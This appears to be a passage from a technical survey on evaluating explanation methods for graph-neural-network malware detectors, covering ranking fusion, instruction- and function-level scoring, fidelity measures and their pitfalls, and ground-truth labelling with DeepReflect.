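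The number of edges is also a poor measure of how much code an analyst has to read. Yuan and colleagues convert edges to blocks by taking the blocks at both ends of each selected edge. In a graph with 13,576 edges, the most in Herath and colleagues' data, the top 5% is 679 edges. These touch at most 680 blocks if they form one connected piece, but up to 1,358 if no two edges share a block. A fair comparison of the two rules would therefore give each the same number of blocks.

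### Merging two explainers' rankings

An analyst who has run two explainers has two rankings to reconcile. RankFusion, also from Shokouhinejad and colleagues, replaces each explainer's scores with ranks and merges them edge by edge:

$$r(e) = \begin{cases} \max(r_1(e),\, r_2(e)) & \text{if } |r_1(e) - r_2(e)| < \tau \\ r_{\text{best}}(e) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \tau = \frac{T\,n}{100}$$

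Here $r_1(e)$ and $r_2(e)$ are the two ranks of edge $e$, $n$ is the number of edges in the graph, and $T$ is a percentage set by the user. The rank $r_{\text{best}}$ comes from the more accurate explainer, the one whose subgraphs of the chosen size the detector classifies correctly more often. RankFusion keeps the edges with the highest merged values, so the most important edge must have the largest rank number. Taking the maximum then gives an edge the better of its two ranks.

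The example program has 11 edges, so with $T = 20$ the threshold is 2.2. Suppose that integrated gradients is the more accurate explainer and produced the scores above. Five of the edges might merge as follows:

| Edge | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Difference | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A2 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| A2 to A1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| B1 to B2 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
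| C1 to C2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| C2 to B1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The edge from B1 to B2 keeps its high position even though guided backpropagation ranks it low. RankFusion discards the second ranking where the two rankings differ most, and the merged list doesn't show the difference. The difference column is worth keeping because a large difference is a reason to test that edge on the detector.

The threshold also becomes loose in large graphs. With $T = 5$ and 13,576 edges, an edge that is first in one ranking and 600th in the other counts as agreement and gets first place. Agreement between the explainers is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same detector's gradients.

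### Instructions, blocks and paths

A basic block is the natural unit for a CFG detector and is easy to find in a disassembler. However, a block's score doesn't show which instructions mattered, and a block such as B1 may mean little without the one that follows it.

Higgins and colleagues go down to single instructions with an Assembly Flow Graph (AFG). They replace each block with a chain of its instructions. Edges that entered the block now lead to its first instruction, and edges that left it now start from its last. A2 would become a chain of four nodes. Because AFGs can be very large, Higgins and colleagues use a procedure called Meta-Coarsening to select part of the program first:

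1. Merge connected blocks of the CFG into larger nodes, called supernodes, and add up their features.
2. Train a GNN on these smaller graphs and run integrated gradients on it.
3. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they cover 10% of the nodes.
4. Trace the selected supernodes back to their blocks, and replace the blocks with their instructions.
5. Train a new GNN on these instruction graphs, and run integrated gradients on that.

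The instruction scores therefore explain the new network, not the one that classified the whole program. The new network receives only the selected code and, to save memory, only each instruction's opcode (its basic operation), so it cannot distinguish a call to `send` from a call to `fwrite` by the instruction alone. Even without any merging in step 1, removing the highlighted instructions changed its verdict on only 4.6% of the files it had classified correctly, compared with 62.1% for the original network when its highlighted blocks were removed. Higgins and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the block selection had already captured the important code. The gap also means that the ranking within that selection, which the analyst would read, has little support.

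Merging blocks in step 1 can also lose information. The merging follows the shape of the graph, so an important block and an unimportant one can end up in the same supernode, and the explainer can no longer separate them.

A GNN that works on blocks can give instruction-level explanations if its block features are sums of instruction encodings, as they are in Higgins and colleagues' detector. They consider the new network necessary because they think a block-level GNN cannot give such explanations. An analyst who still has the encodings can treat the addition as the detector's first layer and run integrated gradients on the instructions. With an all-zero baseline, the instruction scores add up exactly to the block's score. For example, if a block has one `xor` that contributes 0.03 and two `mov` instructions that contribute −0.01 each, it scores 0.01, and the analyst can see that the `xor`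 raised the score. These scores explain the detector that produced the verdict, although identical instructions in the same block always get equal scores because addition discards their order.

A path through several blocks gives more context. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (Baral, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts from calls to security-relevant system functions and traces backwards to the program's entry points. From `send` in B2, this method would collect B1, C2 and C1, and it should also collect the loop in A if it follows the decoded address back to the code that wrote it. The result is a sequence of events, which suits an analyst who wants to know how the program reached the theft. The method misses harmful code that makes no recognisable system call, and Baral and colleagues don't claim to cover all malicious behaviour. The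 paths come from the program, not the detector, so an analyst explaining a verdict would still need an explainer to score them.

### Functions and FINER

*FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) ranks whole functions. To show why, the paper uses an Android detector that reads a program as a sequence of opcodes. An ordinary explainer highlighted ten opcodes scattered through a sequence of 28,245, which gave an analyst almost nothing to work with. All five experienced analysts consulted for the paper preferred highlighted functions to highlighted opcodes.

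FINER also covers Windows malware, using a convolutional network (a type of network designed for images) that reads a table of block features. It isn't a GNN, but the step from blocks to functions would be the same. The analyst supplies a tool that divides the program into functions and sets $k$, the number of functions to read. For gradient methods, FINER scores function $F$ by adding up the absolute scores of all the features in its blocks:

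$$S(F) = \sum_{b \in F} \sum_j |e_{bj}|$$

where $e_{bj}$ is the score of feature $j$ in block $b$. For methods that work by altering the input, FINER replaces whole functions with material from benign programs. It then combines several explainers, giving more weight to those whose top $k$ functions lower the malware score most when replaced.

Before any of this, FINER fine-tunes the detector on altered programs. It takes correctly detected malware, replaces the highlighted functions with benign material, and labels the result benign. It also keeps the highlighted functions, replaces the rest, and labels that result malicious. This should make the detector depend more on the highlighted code, but the method assumes the explainer highlighted the right code. If the explainer highlights the startup code in C, FINER would label a version that still contains the password theft as benign, and training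 on it would strengthen the shortcut.

He and colleagues tested the Windows version on 13 files from three malware samples whose malicious functions Downing and colleagues had labelled. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious function ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. FINER averaged 0.90, compared with 0.78 for DeepReflect and 0.68 for integrated gradients on the original detector. These results suggest that fine-tuning didn't just reinforce shortcuts, at least in these three samples. They don't show how much of the gain came from ranking functions, because FINER also changed the detector and combined several explainers.

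A short list of functions accounted for only part of the detector's score. Replacing the top 25 functions lowered the malware score by 0.21 on average in the best configuration. Replacing 350 lowered it by 0.51 on average, but only files with more than 350 functions were included in that average. An analyst who reads 25 functions may find the malicious code but shouldn't assume those functions explain the whole verdict.

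A list of functions also doesn't show where in each function the evidence is, which matters if a function has hundreds of blocks. The analyst can mark the highest-scoring blocks in each listed function to show this. The list doesn't show how the functions connect either. The analysts who tried FINER wanted to see how data and execution pass from one function to another, and a function call graph can show some of this.

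### Why adding block scores favours long functions

There are several ways to turn block scores into a function score, and they can give different rankings. In this invented example, each method puts a different function first:

| Function | Block scores | Sum | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long library routine | 40 blocks at 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Password theft (B) | 0.05, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
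| One-block helper | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The library routine has the largest sum because it has 40 blocks, though none of them stands out. Downing and colleagues also summed block scores, but set negative ones to zero first. Their method and FINER's use of absolute values both favor long functions even more than a plain sum does, because small positive and negative errors no longer cancel and a longer function accumulates more of them. With FINER's absolute values, code that made the program look harmless also counts as much as code that made it look malicious.

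If the scores come from integrated gradients, their signed sum is still the right measure of a function's total contribution, but it is less useful for deciding what to read first. An average corrects for length but favours tiny functions, and it can hide one important block in a long function. The highest block score avoids both problems, but a single unreliable score can put a function at the top. An analyst could rank functions by their highest block score and show the sum beside it.

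*AsmRAG* (2026), a malware detector that compares functions with known code, faces the same problem when it scores whole files. It uses the share of functions that score above a threshold, because ordinary library code would dilute the malicious signal in an average. The paper argues that this resists attackers who pad malware with benign code, but adding harmless functions also lowers the share, though it would not lower a plain count of high-scoring functions.

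The choice of method had a large effect in He and colleagues' tests. They also tried picking the functions that contained the most top-ranked features instead of adding up scores. With integrated gradients on the Windows detector, only about half of the functions picked this way matched those chosen by adding up scores, and replacing the functions picked this way lowered the malware score 46% less.

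### Setting the cut-off in advance

An analyst who keeps reading down the ranking will eventually find something that looks suspicious, such as a network call or a decoding loop, because ordinary programs contain these too. If the analyst stops there, the explanation will seem to have led to the suspicious code. The analyst should therefore decide how far down the ranking to read before opening the code.

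*PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark for explainers on power-grid graphs, points out that no size is correct for every program. It lists three common rules: keep a fixed share, a fixed number, or everything above a threshold. With a fixed share, such as Higgins and colleagues' 10% of nodes, the amount to read grows with the program. A fixed number keeps the workload steady but may select too much of a small program. One file in the FINER test had only 25 functions, so a list of 25 would have included all of them.

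Thresholds are harder to apply across programs. *Zorro* (2021) tested a rule that rescales each explanation's scores from 0 to 1 and keeps everything above 0.01. The size of the result varied widely, depending on how the scores were distributed. Baral and colleagues, whose scores come from hand-written rules, warn that a raw block score of 50 can mean different things in different programs. They rescale path scores within each program, but the top path then normally scores 1 even if the program is harmless, so any threshold below 1 will flag that path.

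Downing and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each labelled sample so that DeepReflect would find 80% of that sample's malicious functions. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but an analyst with an unknown file doesn't have the labels needed to set the threshold this way.

Another option is to use the detector's verdict to set the size. *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) looks for the smallest change to a graph that alters the prediction. For malware, the analyst could remove blocks in ranked order until the verdict changes. This requires no judgement about the code, but changing a confident verdict may take hundreds of removals, and the last few graphs may look nothing like a real program.

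For routine work, it is probably most practical to read a fixed number of functions, chosen to fit the time available. In the study by He and colleagues, analysts needed about 26 minutes for samples that averaged 71 functions, or 22 seconds per function. At that pace, 25 functions would take about nine minutes, though a complicated function can take far longer. Before opening the file, the analyst should write down the number, the unit, and the rule for combining scores. If the scores just above and below the cut-off are nearly equal, their order is close to arbitrary, and the analyst should note that too. The analyst can still read further, but should record any later discovery as found outside the explanation.

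## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the detector

Most researchers test faithfulness by removing or isolating the highlighted code and running the detector again. These tests are easy to run because they don't need labels marking which code is malicious.

### Fidelity on the three-region program

Four measures are common. Subgraph accuracy is the share of files that the detector classifies correctly when it receives only the explanatory subgraph. Sparsity normally means the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. Fidelity+ and Fidelity− measure how far the detector's score falls:

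$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus G_S) \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = f(G) - f(G_S)$$

$G$ is the whole graph, $G_S$ is the explanatory subgraph (the highlighted code), and $f$ is the detector's score for its original verdict. Fidelity+ is the drop in this score when the highlighted code is removed, and Fidelity− is the drop when only the highlighted code is kept. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. Researchers usually average both over many files.

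The scores used earlier to calculate Shapley values are enough to work out both measures for the example program, which scores 0.95 as a whole:

| Highlighted code | Score without it | Fidelity+ | Score on its own | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (decoding loop) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| B (password theft) | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C (startup code) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
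| A and C | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Regions A, B and C each contain three of the nine blocks, so each has a sparsity of 67%. The startup code ranks first on both measures, as it did with the Shapley values.

Highlighting A and C together improves both measures, and highlighting the whole program gives the best possible values, 0.85 and 0. Comparing explainers is therefore fair only at equal sparsity. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that an explanation can get a good Fidelity− by including many redundant edges.

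Fidelity+ can also miss code that the detector uses. If A and C were each enough for a score of 0.95, removing either one would leave the score unchanged, so each would have a Fidelity+ of zero. Fidelity− would identify both, because keeping either one alone would preserve the score.

### One name for several measures

Many studies count changed verdicts instead of measuring the drop in the score. Suppose the example detector calls a file malicious at 0.60 or above. Removing C changes the verdict and keeping only C preserves it, so C gets the best possible result, 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. A and B both get the worst, 0 and 1, although A affects the score about twice as much as B.

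Higgins and colleagues count verdicts this way and combine the two results in a characterisation score, the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

$$\text{characterisation} = \frac{2\,\text{Fid}^+\,(1-\text{Fid}^-)}{\text{Fid}^+ + (1-\text{Fid}^-)}$$

With the figures in the table, C scores 0.56, A 0.25 and B 0.14. Higgins and colleagues regard 0.6 as good. On ordinary CFGs, with about 10% of the blocks highlighted, their explanations scored 0.805 for benign files but only 0.587 for malicious ones, which an analyst is more likely to be reading. The researchers tested only files the detector had classified correctly, so the results may not apply to explanations of false alarms.

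The score can also depend on whether the differences keep their sign. Shokouhinejad and colleagues average the raw differences, as in the formulas above, while *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines both measures with absolute differences. If keeping only the highlighted code lowers one file's score by 0.20 and raises another's by 0.20, the average raw difference is a perfect 0, but the average absolute difference is 0.20.

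Some papers swap the names Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. *QGShap* (2025) computes Fidelity+ by keeping the highlighted nodes and Fidelity− by removing them. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) introduces Fidelity+ as the effect of removing important nodes, then defines it as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction. Papers also define sparsity differently. Shokouhinejad and colleagues use it for the share of edges *kept*, so an explanation with 5% sparsity in their plots is very small. Under the usual definition, the share removed, it would be nearly the whole program.

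### The 2025 consistency study

Shokouhinejad and colleagues compared five explainers on their malware detector. They used 1,117 malicious files from the BODMAS collection, 1,029 malicious files from the PE Malware Machine Learning dataset, and 510 benign files from DikeDataset. They describe this set as balanced, although about four fifths of the files are malicious.

The detector was run on subgraphs containing the most important 5% to 95% of each graph's edges. The three gradient methods (integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and saliency) had the highest subgraph accuracy, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer. The gradient methods also had the best Fidelity+ and Fidelity−.

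The explainers ranked in the same order whether the researchers kept the top edges wherever they were or used Greedy Edge-wise Composition to grow one connected subgraph. But growing a connected subgraph nearly doubled GNNExplainer's accuracy at most subgraph sizes. Its edge scores were the same in both cases, so some of its poor result with scattered edges must come from how the detector handles fragments.

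The excess of malicious files also makes the accuracies hard to interpret. If a detector called every fragment malicious, whichever blocks it contained, any explainer would have a subgraph accuracy of 80.8% on these files and a Fidelity− (counted in changed verdicts) of at most about 0.2, which looks good. Separate results for benign and malicious files would reveal the problem, as would a comparison with randomly chosen edges. The study compares the five explainers only with each other. Because they were all tested on the same detector and files, the ranking is still informative, but it doesn't show how much better than chance any of them was.

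The study's other measure is consistency. For each program, Shokouhinejad and colleagues made 20 slightly altered graphs, ten by removing random blocks and ten by removing random edges. From a set of $|X|$ blocks or edges, they removed

$$\lceil \log |X| + 0.01\,|X| \rceil$$

With natural logarithms, this is 17 blocks from a 1,000-block program but three from the nine-block example, which is too many to count as a small change. They kept an altered graph only if the detector gave the same verdict and its whole-graph embedding stayed similar. The printed condition requires a cosine similarity *below* a threshold of 0.01 to 0.03, which would select very dissimilar embeddings. They probably meant cosine distance, which is low for similar embeddings.

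They then calculated each explainer's fidelity on the altered graphs and took the range:

$$\Delta^+ = \max_i \text{Fid}^+(G'_i) - \min_i \text{Fid}^+(G'_i)$$

$\Delta^-$ is the same range for Fidelity−, and a smaller range counts as more consistent. The ranges were generally narrow for Fidelity+ and somewhat wider for Fidelity−, but neither range measures whether the explainer highlighted the same code each time. If it highlights block A in one altered graph and block C in another, and removing either lowers the score by 0.30, $\Delta^+$ is zero. An explainer that always picks a block the detector ignores would also have a $\Delta^+$ near zero. To find out whether a small change to the program would send them to different code, an analyst has to compare the highlighted blocks directly.

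An earlier comparison on malware CFGs, *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware Analysis* (Warmsley, Waagen and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar ranking. Gradient-based methods needed less computation than perturbation-based ones, which work by altering the graph, and did better on measures such as fidelity and sparsity. In 2026 Higgins and colleagues compared the three gradient methods with one another, and integrated gradients usually came first. Their work comes from the same research group as the consistency study, but the 2022 comparison doesn't, so there is reasonable support for trying a gradient method first. That support is weaker because the studies all used much the same kind of test, and a flaw in the test could favour the same methods every time.

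### Cut graphs are unlike real programs

The most common objection to fidelity is that measuring it requires running the detector on out-of-distribution inputs. No compiler produces a program containing only C1 and C2, so the detector may give that fragment a low malware score because it is unlike the training data rather than because it lacks evidence of malware.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) shows the effect on molecules. The detector embedded explanatory subgraphs from a toxic molecule closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones. The paper concludes that faithfulness scores cannot support general conclusions about explainers. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that the explanatory subgraphs and the graphs left after removing them both differed clearly from the original graphs, so the problem affects Fidelity+ as well as Fidelity−.

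*GInX-Eval* answers this objection by retraining the model on cut graphs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but this tests a new detector instead of the original. If every training graph lacks region C, the new detector may learn to recognise the decoding loop in A instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. That would show that the files contain useful evidence besides C, but the original detector could still have relied on C.

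Robust fidelity keeps the original detector but removes fewer edges. Its version of Fidelity+ removes a random share $\alpha_1$ of the highlighted edges, and its version of Fidelity− keeps all the highlighted edges and a random share $\alpha_2$ of the others. For a program with 1,000 edges, 50 of them highlighted, the first test removes only five edges when $\alpha_1 = 0.1$. When $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, the second keeps 855 of the other 950 edges, so the detector receives 905 edges instead of the 50 it would receive under standard Fidelity−. In the paper's own check on small synthetic graphs, keeping 90% of the other edges left the graphs close to the original distribution.

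Smaller cuts produce smaller changes in the score, so the result has to be an average over many random draws. The graphs also remain partly unrealistic, because no compiler would generate a program with 5% or 10% of its jumps missing.

The way a test changes the graph can affect which method scores highest. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues measured how well the explanations from three GNNs preserved the verdict when the rest of the graph changed. When they replaced the rest with material from another graph and also deleted random edges, LECI came first with 81 and GSAT second with 78. When they only deleted random edges, GSAT came first with 84 and LECI second with 82. They conclude that interpreting a faithfulness score requires knowing which changes the test allowed.

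They also prove that Fidelity+ does not depend on the number of irrelevant edges in the explanation, so it does not penalize padding. Robust Fidelity+ has the same defect, because it removes each edge with the same probability however many edges there are. They correct this by deleting a fixed number of edges from every explanation, based on the average graph size in the dataset. For example, suppose the test deletes two edges at random. If an explanation consists of five relevant edges, both deleted edges are always relevant, but if it also contains 45 irrelevant edges, the test deletes at least one relevant edge only 19% of the time, so the padded explanation scores worse. In their experiment, enlarging the explanation from 30% to 90% of the graph lowered the corrected measure from 54 to 34, while robust Fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21.

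### What it means to remove an edge

"Removing an edge" can mean two different operations. In the GCN formula, A2's first-round vector used 0.5 of its own features and 0.35 of A1's. Software can block only the message from A1, which leaves the weight on A2's own features at 0.5. Or it can delete the edge and recalculate the number of neighbours, in which case A2's $d$ falls from 2 to 1 and the weight on its own features doubles to 1.

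Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni tested whether this matters in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026). They built two versions of integrated gradients, one for each operation, and scored each version's ranking under both operations. They used nine datasets of molecules, social networks and synthetic graphs, and trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and network type. For GCNs and attention networks, 11 combinations were suitable for analysis, and in nine of them each ranking scored better under the operation it was built for.

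An explainer can therefore appear more faithful because its method matches the test. The GNNExplainer implementation in the widely used PyTorch Geometric library weakens messages but does not change the neighbour counts. A test that rebuilds the graph from the remaining edges recalculates those counts, which may put this version of GNNExplainer at a disadvantage on a GCN detector. This difference does not arise in a graph isomorphism network (GIN), because it adds up neighbours' messages without dividing by the number of neighbours.

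Di Mauro and colleagues don't call either operation correct. Deletion is better for testing what the detector would do with a program that lacked a jump, while blocking the message is better for testing whether information passing along the jump affected the verdict. Their results also changed in some cases when they measured the output as a probability instead of the raw score before softmax, or when they removed both directions of a connection together instead of one at a time.

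### When the choice of nodes gives away the verdict

Some GNNs are designed to produce their own explanations. An extractor takes the whole graph as input and selects a subgraph, and a classifier gives the verdict using only that subgraph. The selection therefore seems faithful by construction.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how an explanation can be unfaithful to the model. In its example, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node as the explanation if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means "more blue". The model's predictions are always correct, but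 its explanations never include a red or blue node. In a malware detector, the startup block and the exit block could serve the same purpose, because nearly every program has both.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that several published designs can reach optimal accuracy this way. They also trained models to do it deliberately, which gave them explanations that they knew to be unfaithful, and checked how many of these each measure rejected. These are the results for one of the three designs they tested:

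| Task | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12% | 20% | 0% | 48% |
| Handwritten digits | 88% | 58% | 99% | 100% |
| Mutagenic molecules | 59% | 5% | 72% | 96% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 8% | 44% | 4% | 54% |

Their own measure, the extension sufficiency test (EST), keeps the explanation, adds back many different parts of the graph, and records the largest change in the output. Suppose the extractor selects the green node as the explanation because a graph has more red nodes than blue ones. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes. The extractor treats this tie like a red majority, so it selects green again and the verdict doesn't change. Fidelity− therefore doesn't detect a problem. EST will eventually add back a few blue nodes without the red ones, which changes the verdict. However, EST can reject a faithful explanation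 because one of the many graphs it tries is out-of-distribution, and it can't detect irrelevant code in an explanation that also contains the relevant code.

Such explanations can also arise without deliberate training. One model trained normally on the red and blue nodes was 98.9% accurate, yet EST rejected 87% of its explanations, some of which consisted of the green and violet nodes.

Most explainers for malware graphs are separate from the detector, whose weights are fixed, so the detector can't learn a private code from the explainer. However, Herath and colleagues trained CFGExplainer's scoring network together with a surrogate classifier, and those two could develop such a code. The scoring network receives only one block's embedding at a time, but that embedding also contains information from nearby blocks. They then tested the selected blocks on the original detector, so a code that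 only the surrogate could use wouldn't have improved their results.

This test misses a milder form of leakage. An explainer trained on the detector's verdicts can select blocks that reproduce a verdict even if those blocks played little part in the original decision. In the example program, region B, the password theft, has a malware score of 0.20 on its own, and so a benign score of 0.80. The explainer could return region B as the explanation for a *benign* verdict, and the detector would classify it as benign. An analyst can check for this by using the explainer to find the smallest subgraph that supports the opposite verdict. If it finds one just as easily, a low Fidelity− is weak evidence that the original explanation is faithful.

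### Removed blocks that are still there

Fidelity also depends on whether the software removes everything it should. According to Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, standard Fidelity− deletes the irrelevant edges and sets the irrelevant features to zero. CFGExplainer's published pruning step deletes only the edges, so a pruned block may still influence the detector.

Pruning a block can increase the weight of its own features. A1 has three neighbours, so under the GCN rule its own features have a weight of 0.25 in the first round. Once CFGExplainer has pruned A1, it has no neighbours, and that weight rises to 1. This happens only if the software adds the link from each block to itself after pruning. If the link is already in the table of connections when CFGExplainer clears the block's row and column, the block's features have no effect.

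The code Herath and colleagues released may differ from the published algorithm, so anyone who uses it should check whether pruned blocks still contribute to the detector's output. A simple test is to prune a block, replace its features with random numbers and run the detector again to see whether the output changes. Blanking the features of pruned blocks and repeating the accuracy test would then show how much of CFGExplainer's lead over the other explainers remains.

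Tests that remove edges can have a similar problem. Higgins and colleagues build the graph for Fidelity+ from the edges that the explainer does not highlight. If an explainer highlights only the two edges of the loop between A1 and A2, A2 disappears, but A1 stays, with all its features, because it still has edges to A3 and C2. Fidelity+ then measures the effect of removing the loop and A2, so an analyst would be wrong to read it as a test of both blocks.

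### A test protocol

These checks address most of the problems above, and an analyst can run all of them without labelled code.

1. **Write down the measure.** Record the formula, the size of the explanation, and whether the test removes edges, features or both. Record also whether the software recalculates neighbour counts, and whether the output is a probability or a verdict. If the question doesn't settle how to remove an edge, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend trying both ways.

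2. **Compare with random subgraphs.** For each file, draw 99 random subgraphs with as many blocks as the explanation, and make them connected if the explanation is. A subgraph that was itself chosen at random would beat all 99 only one time in a hundred. Cutting the graph affects the random subgraphs too, so this also removes some of the out-of-distribution effect. Report malicious and benign files separately. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) uses a related baseline, which shuffles the explanation's scores and compares the faithfulness of the two versions. It reports a ratio that is 1 when the real explanation is no better than the shuffled one.

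3. **Randomise the detector's weights.** Replace the trained weights with random numbers and run the explainer again. The new detector has learned nothing about malware, so the ranking should change a great deal. If it doesn't, the explainer is probably responding to the shape of the graph, for instance by favouring blocks with many connections. This check is particularly relevant to guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at every ReLU whatever the detector has learned.

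4. **Repeat with different random seeds.** Run any explainer that involves randomness at least five times on the same file. Nerini and colleagues found GNNExplainer's scores very similar between runs, but Di Mauro and colleagues found that its *rankings* were often only weakly correlated, and in a pilot test they hadn't reliably settled after 1,600 optimisation steps. To learn whether an explanation reflects malware in general or one training run, retrain the detector with several seeds as well. Explanations from the same trained detector are not independent evidence about the training method, however many files they cover.

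5. **Measure the overlap between explainers.** Divide the number of blocks that both explainers highlight by the number that at least one of them highlights. Two random selections of 10% of the blocks would have an overlap of about 0.05, so 0.30 is well above chance even though it sounds low. Choose explainers that work differently, such as integrated gradients and SubgraphX. Low overlap doesn't show which one is wrong, or that either is, since two regions may each be enough for the verdict.

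6. **Add corrected fidelity measures.** Use robust Fidelity− to reduce the out-of-distribution problem, a fixed number of deletions to penalise padding, and EST to look for explanations that leave out the real evidence. If the ordinary and corrected measures disagree, look at the altered graphs that caused it before choosing between them.

The random-weight test and the retrained detectors are needed only once for each version of the detector. The random subgraphs are needed for every file, but they take little time to run. If one run of the detector takes a millisecond, two runs for each of 99 subgraphs take about a fifth of a second. If an explanation does no better than those subgraphs, the analyst has no reason to read its blocks first.

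## Testing whether the highlighted code is malicious

An explanation that clearly beats random subgraphs probably highlights code that the detector used. Measuring how accurately it locates malicious code requires ground-truth labels, which mark the malicious parts of a program and don't depend on the detector's scores. Few studies have these labels, because making them requires reading a whole program or finding its source code, which malware authors rarely publish.

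### Deciding what counts as malicious

Downing and colleagues counted a function as malicious if it belonged to a core component of the malware, such as one that logs keystrokes, sends spam or receives the attacker's commands. This rule was easiest to apply when they had the source code. Without it, they sometimes couldn't tell what a function was for. For example, malware may change a registry key (a stored Windows setting) for many reasons. When the reason was unclear, they loosely labelled the change an attempt to evade defences. They accept that such labels can be subjective and depend on the analyst's experience.

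In the example program, B2 is malicious under any sensible labelling rule, but whether the decoding loop in region A is malicious is a matter of judgement. Suppose an explainer highlights A1, A2 and B2. If only B2 counts as malicious, precision is 33% and recall is 100%. If all of A and B count, because together they carry out the theft, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. Labellers should therefore write down their rule before they see any explanation, or they may gradually adjust it to fit what the explainer highlighted.

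### Precision, recall and chance

Suppose a program has 2,000 functions, 40 of them malicious. An explainer highlights 100 functions, and 30 of those are malicious.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not highlighted | 10 | 1,890 | 1,900 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Precision is the share of highlighted functions that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious functions that the explainer highlighted:

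$$\text{precision} = \frac{30}{100} = 30\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{30}{40} = 75\%$$

A precision of 30% looks poor, but only 2% of the program's functions are malicious, so 100 functions chosen at random would include two malicious ones on average. The explainer does 15 times better than chance:

$$\frac{30/100}{40/2000} = 15$$

An analyst reading the highlighted functions in random order would reach the first malicious one after about three functions on average, compared with about 49 when reading the whole program in random order. With only 40 malicious functions to find, no list of 100 functions could have a precision above 40%.

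Accuracy is much less informative. The explainer classifies 1,920 of the 2,000 functions correctly, an accuracy of 96%, but highlighting nothing would give 98%.

Mistakes in the labels also affect these figures. Suppose the labellers overlooked ten more malicious functions. If the explainer highlighted six of the ten, its true precision is 36% and its true recall is 72%. If it highlighted none of them, its precision is still 30% but its true recall is 60%. Overlooked functions can make measured precision too low, and measured recall too low or too high.

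### DeepReflect and labels from source code

Downing and colleagues built DeepReflect to find malicious functions without any labelled training data. It uses an autoencoder trained only on benign programs, which learns to reproduce the features of ordinary code. When it processes malware, it should reproduce familiar blocks well and unfamiliar ones badly. Each block's score is its reconstruction error:

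$$e_b = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{j=1}^{18}(x_{bj} - \hat{x}_{bj})^2$$

Here $x_{bj}$ is feature $j$ of block $b$, and $\hat{x}_{bj}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. DeepReflect highlights blocks whose error exceeds a threshold. Its results bear only on whether software can locate malicious code, because it doesn't explain a detector's verdict. It actually locates code that is *unusual* compared with its training set. If no benign program in the set used the network, every network function would look suspicious. If the set included remote-desktop software, DeepReflect might miss the same functions in malware.

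Downing and colleagues obtained the source code of three malicious programs: rbot, a 2004 botnet program controlled through chat channels, and the banking malware pegasus and carbanak. They found the malicious functions in the source, then located them in the compiled files by matching strings and API calls. They labelled the blocks in those functions malicious and all other blocks benign.

Downing and colleagues couldn't locate 14% to 30% of the malicious functions, depending on the program. Some had no recognisable strings or calls left after compilation, and the disassembler had lost others. These functions stayed in the data labelled as benign, so any that DeepReflect highlighted counted as false positives. Its real false positive rate is therefore lower than the measured one, as they point out. Its real recall could be higher or lower.

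Some labels were also wrong at first. In pegasus, DeepReflect highlighted a function that erases the history of remote-desktop connections and another that starts a thread to interact with the victim's Windows services. Both counted as false positives until the researchers rechecked them and decided they were malicious. The corrections seem right, but rechecking mainly highlighted functions that were labeled benign tends to raise the tool's score. Rechecking a random sample of the functions that DeepReflect had not highlighted would have balanced this. The FINER results depend on labels from the same three programs.

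The main comparison was with capa, which searches for known capabilities using hand-written rules. DeepReflect found 80% of the malicious components and capa found 43%, but the researchers chose DeepReflect's thresholds to reach that 80%. Almost any scoring method could reach 80% recall if it highlighted enough code, so the number of harmless functions it highlights matters just as much. A fairer comparison would measure both tools' recall at the same number of highlighted harmless functions.

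DeepReflect flagged a keylogging function that capa missed. The function looked up its API calls at run time, so capa's rules had no names to match.

Downing and colleagues also compared DeepReflect with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for a classifier's inputs, and DeepReflect ranked the malicious functions better. Their classifier predicted malware families, with 83.9% accuracy on test files, from simpler features than DeepReflect used. This setup puts SHAP at a disadvantage unrelated to its quality as an explainer. If many families log keystrokes in similar ways, keylogging code does little to distinguish them, and a faithful explanation of the classifier would leave it out.

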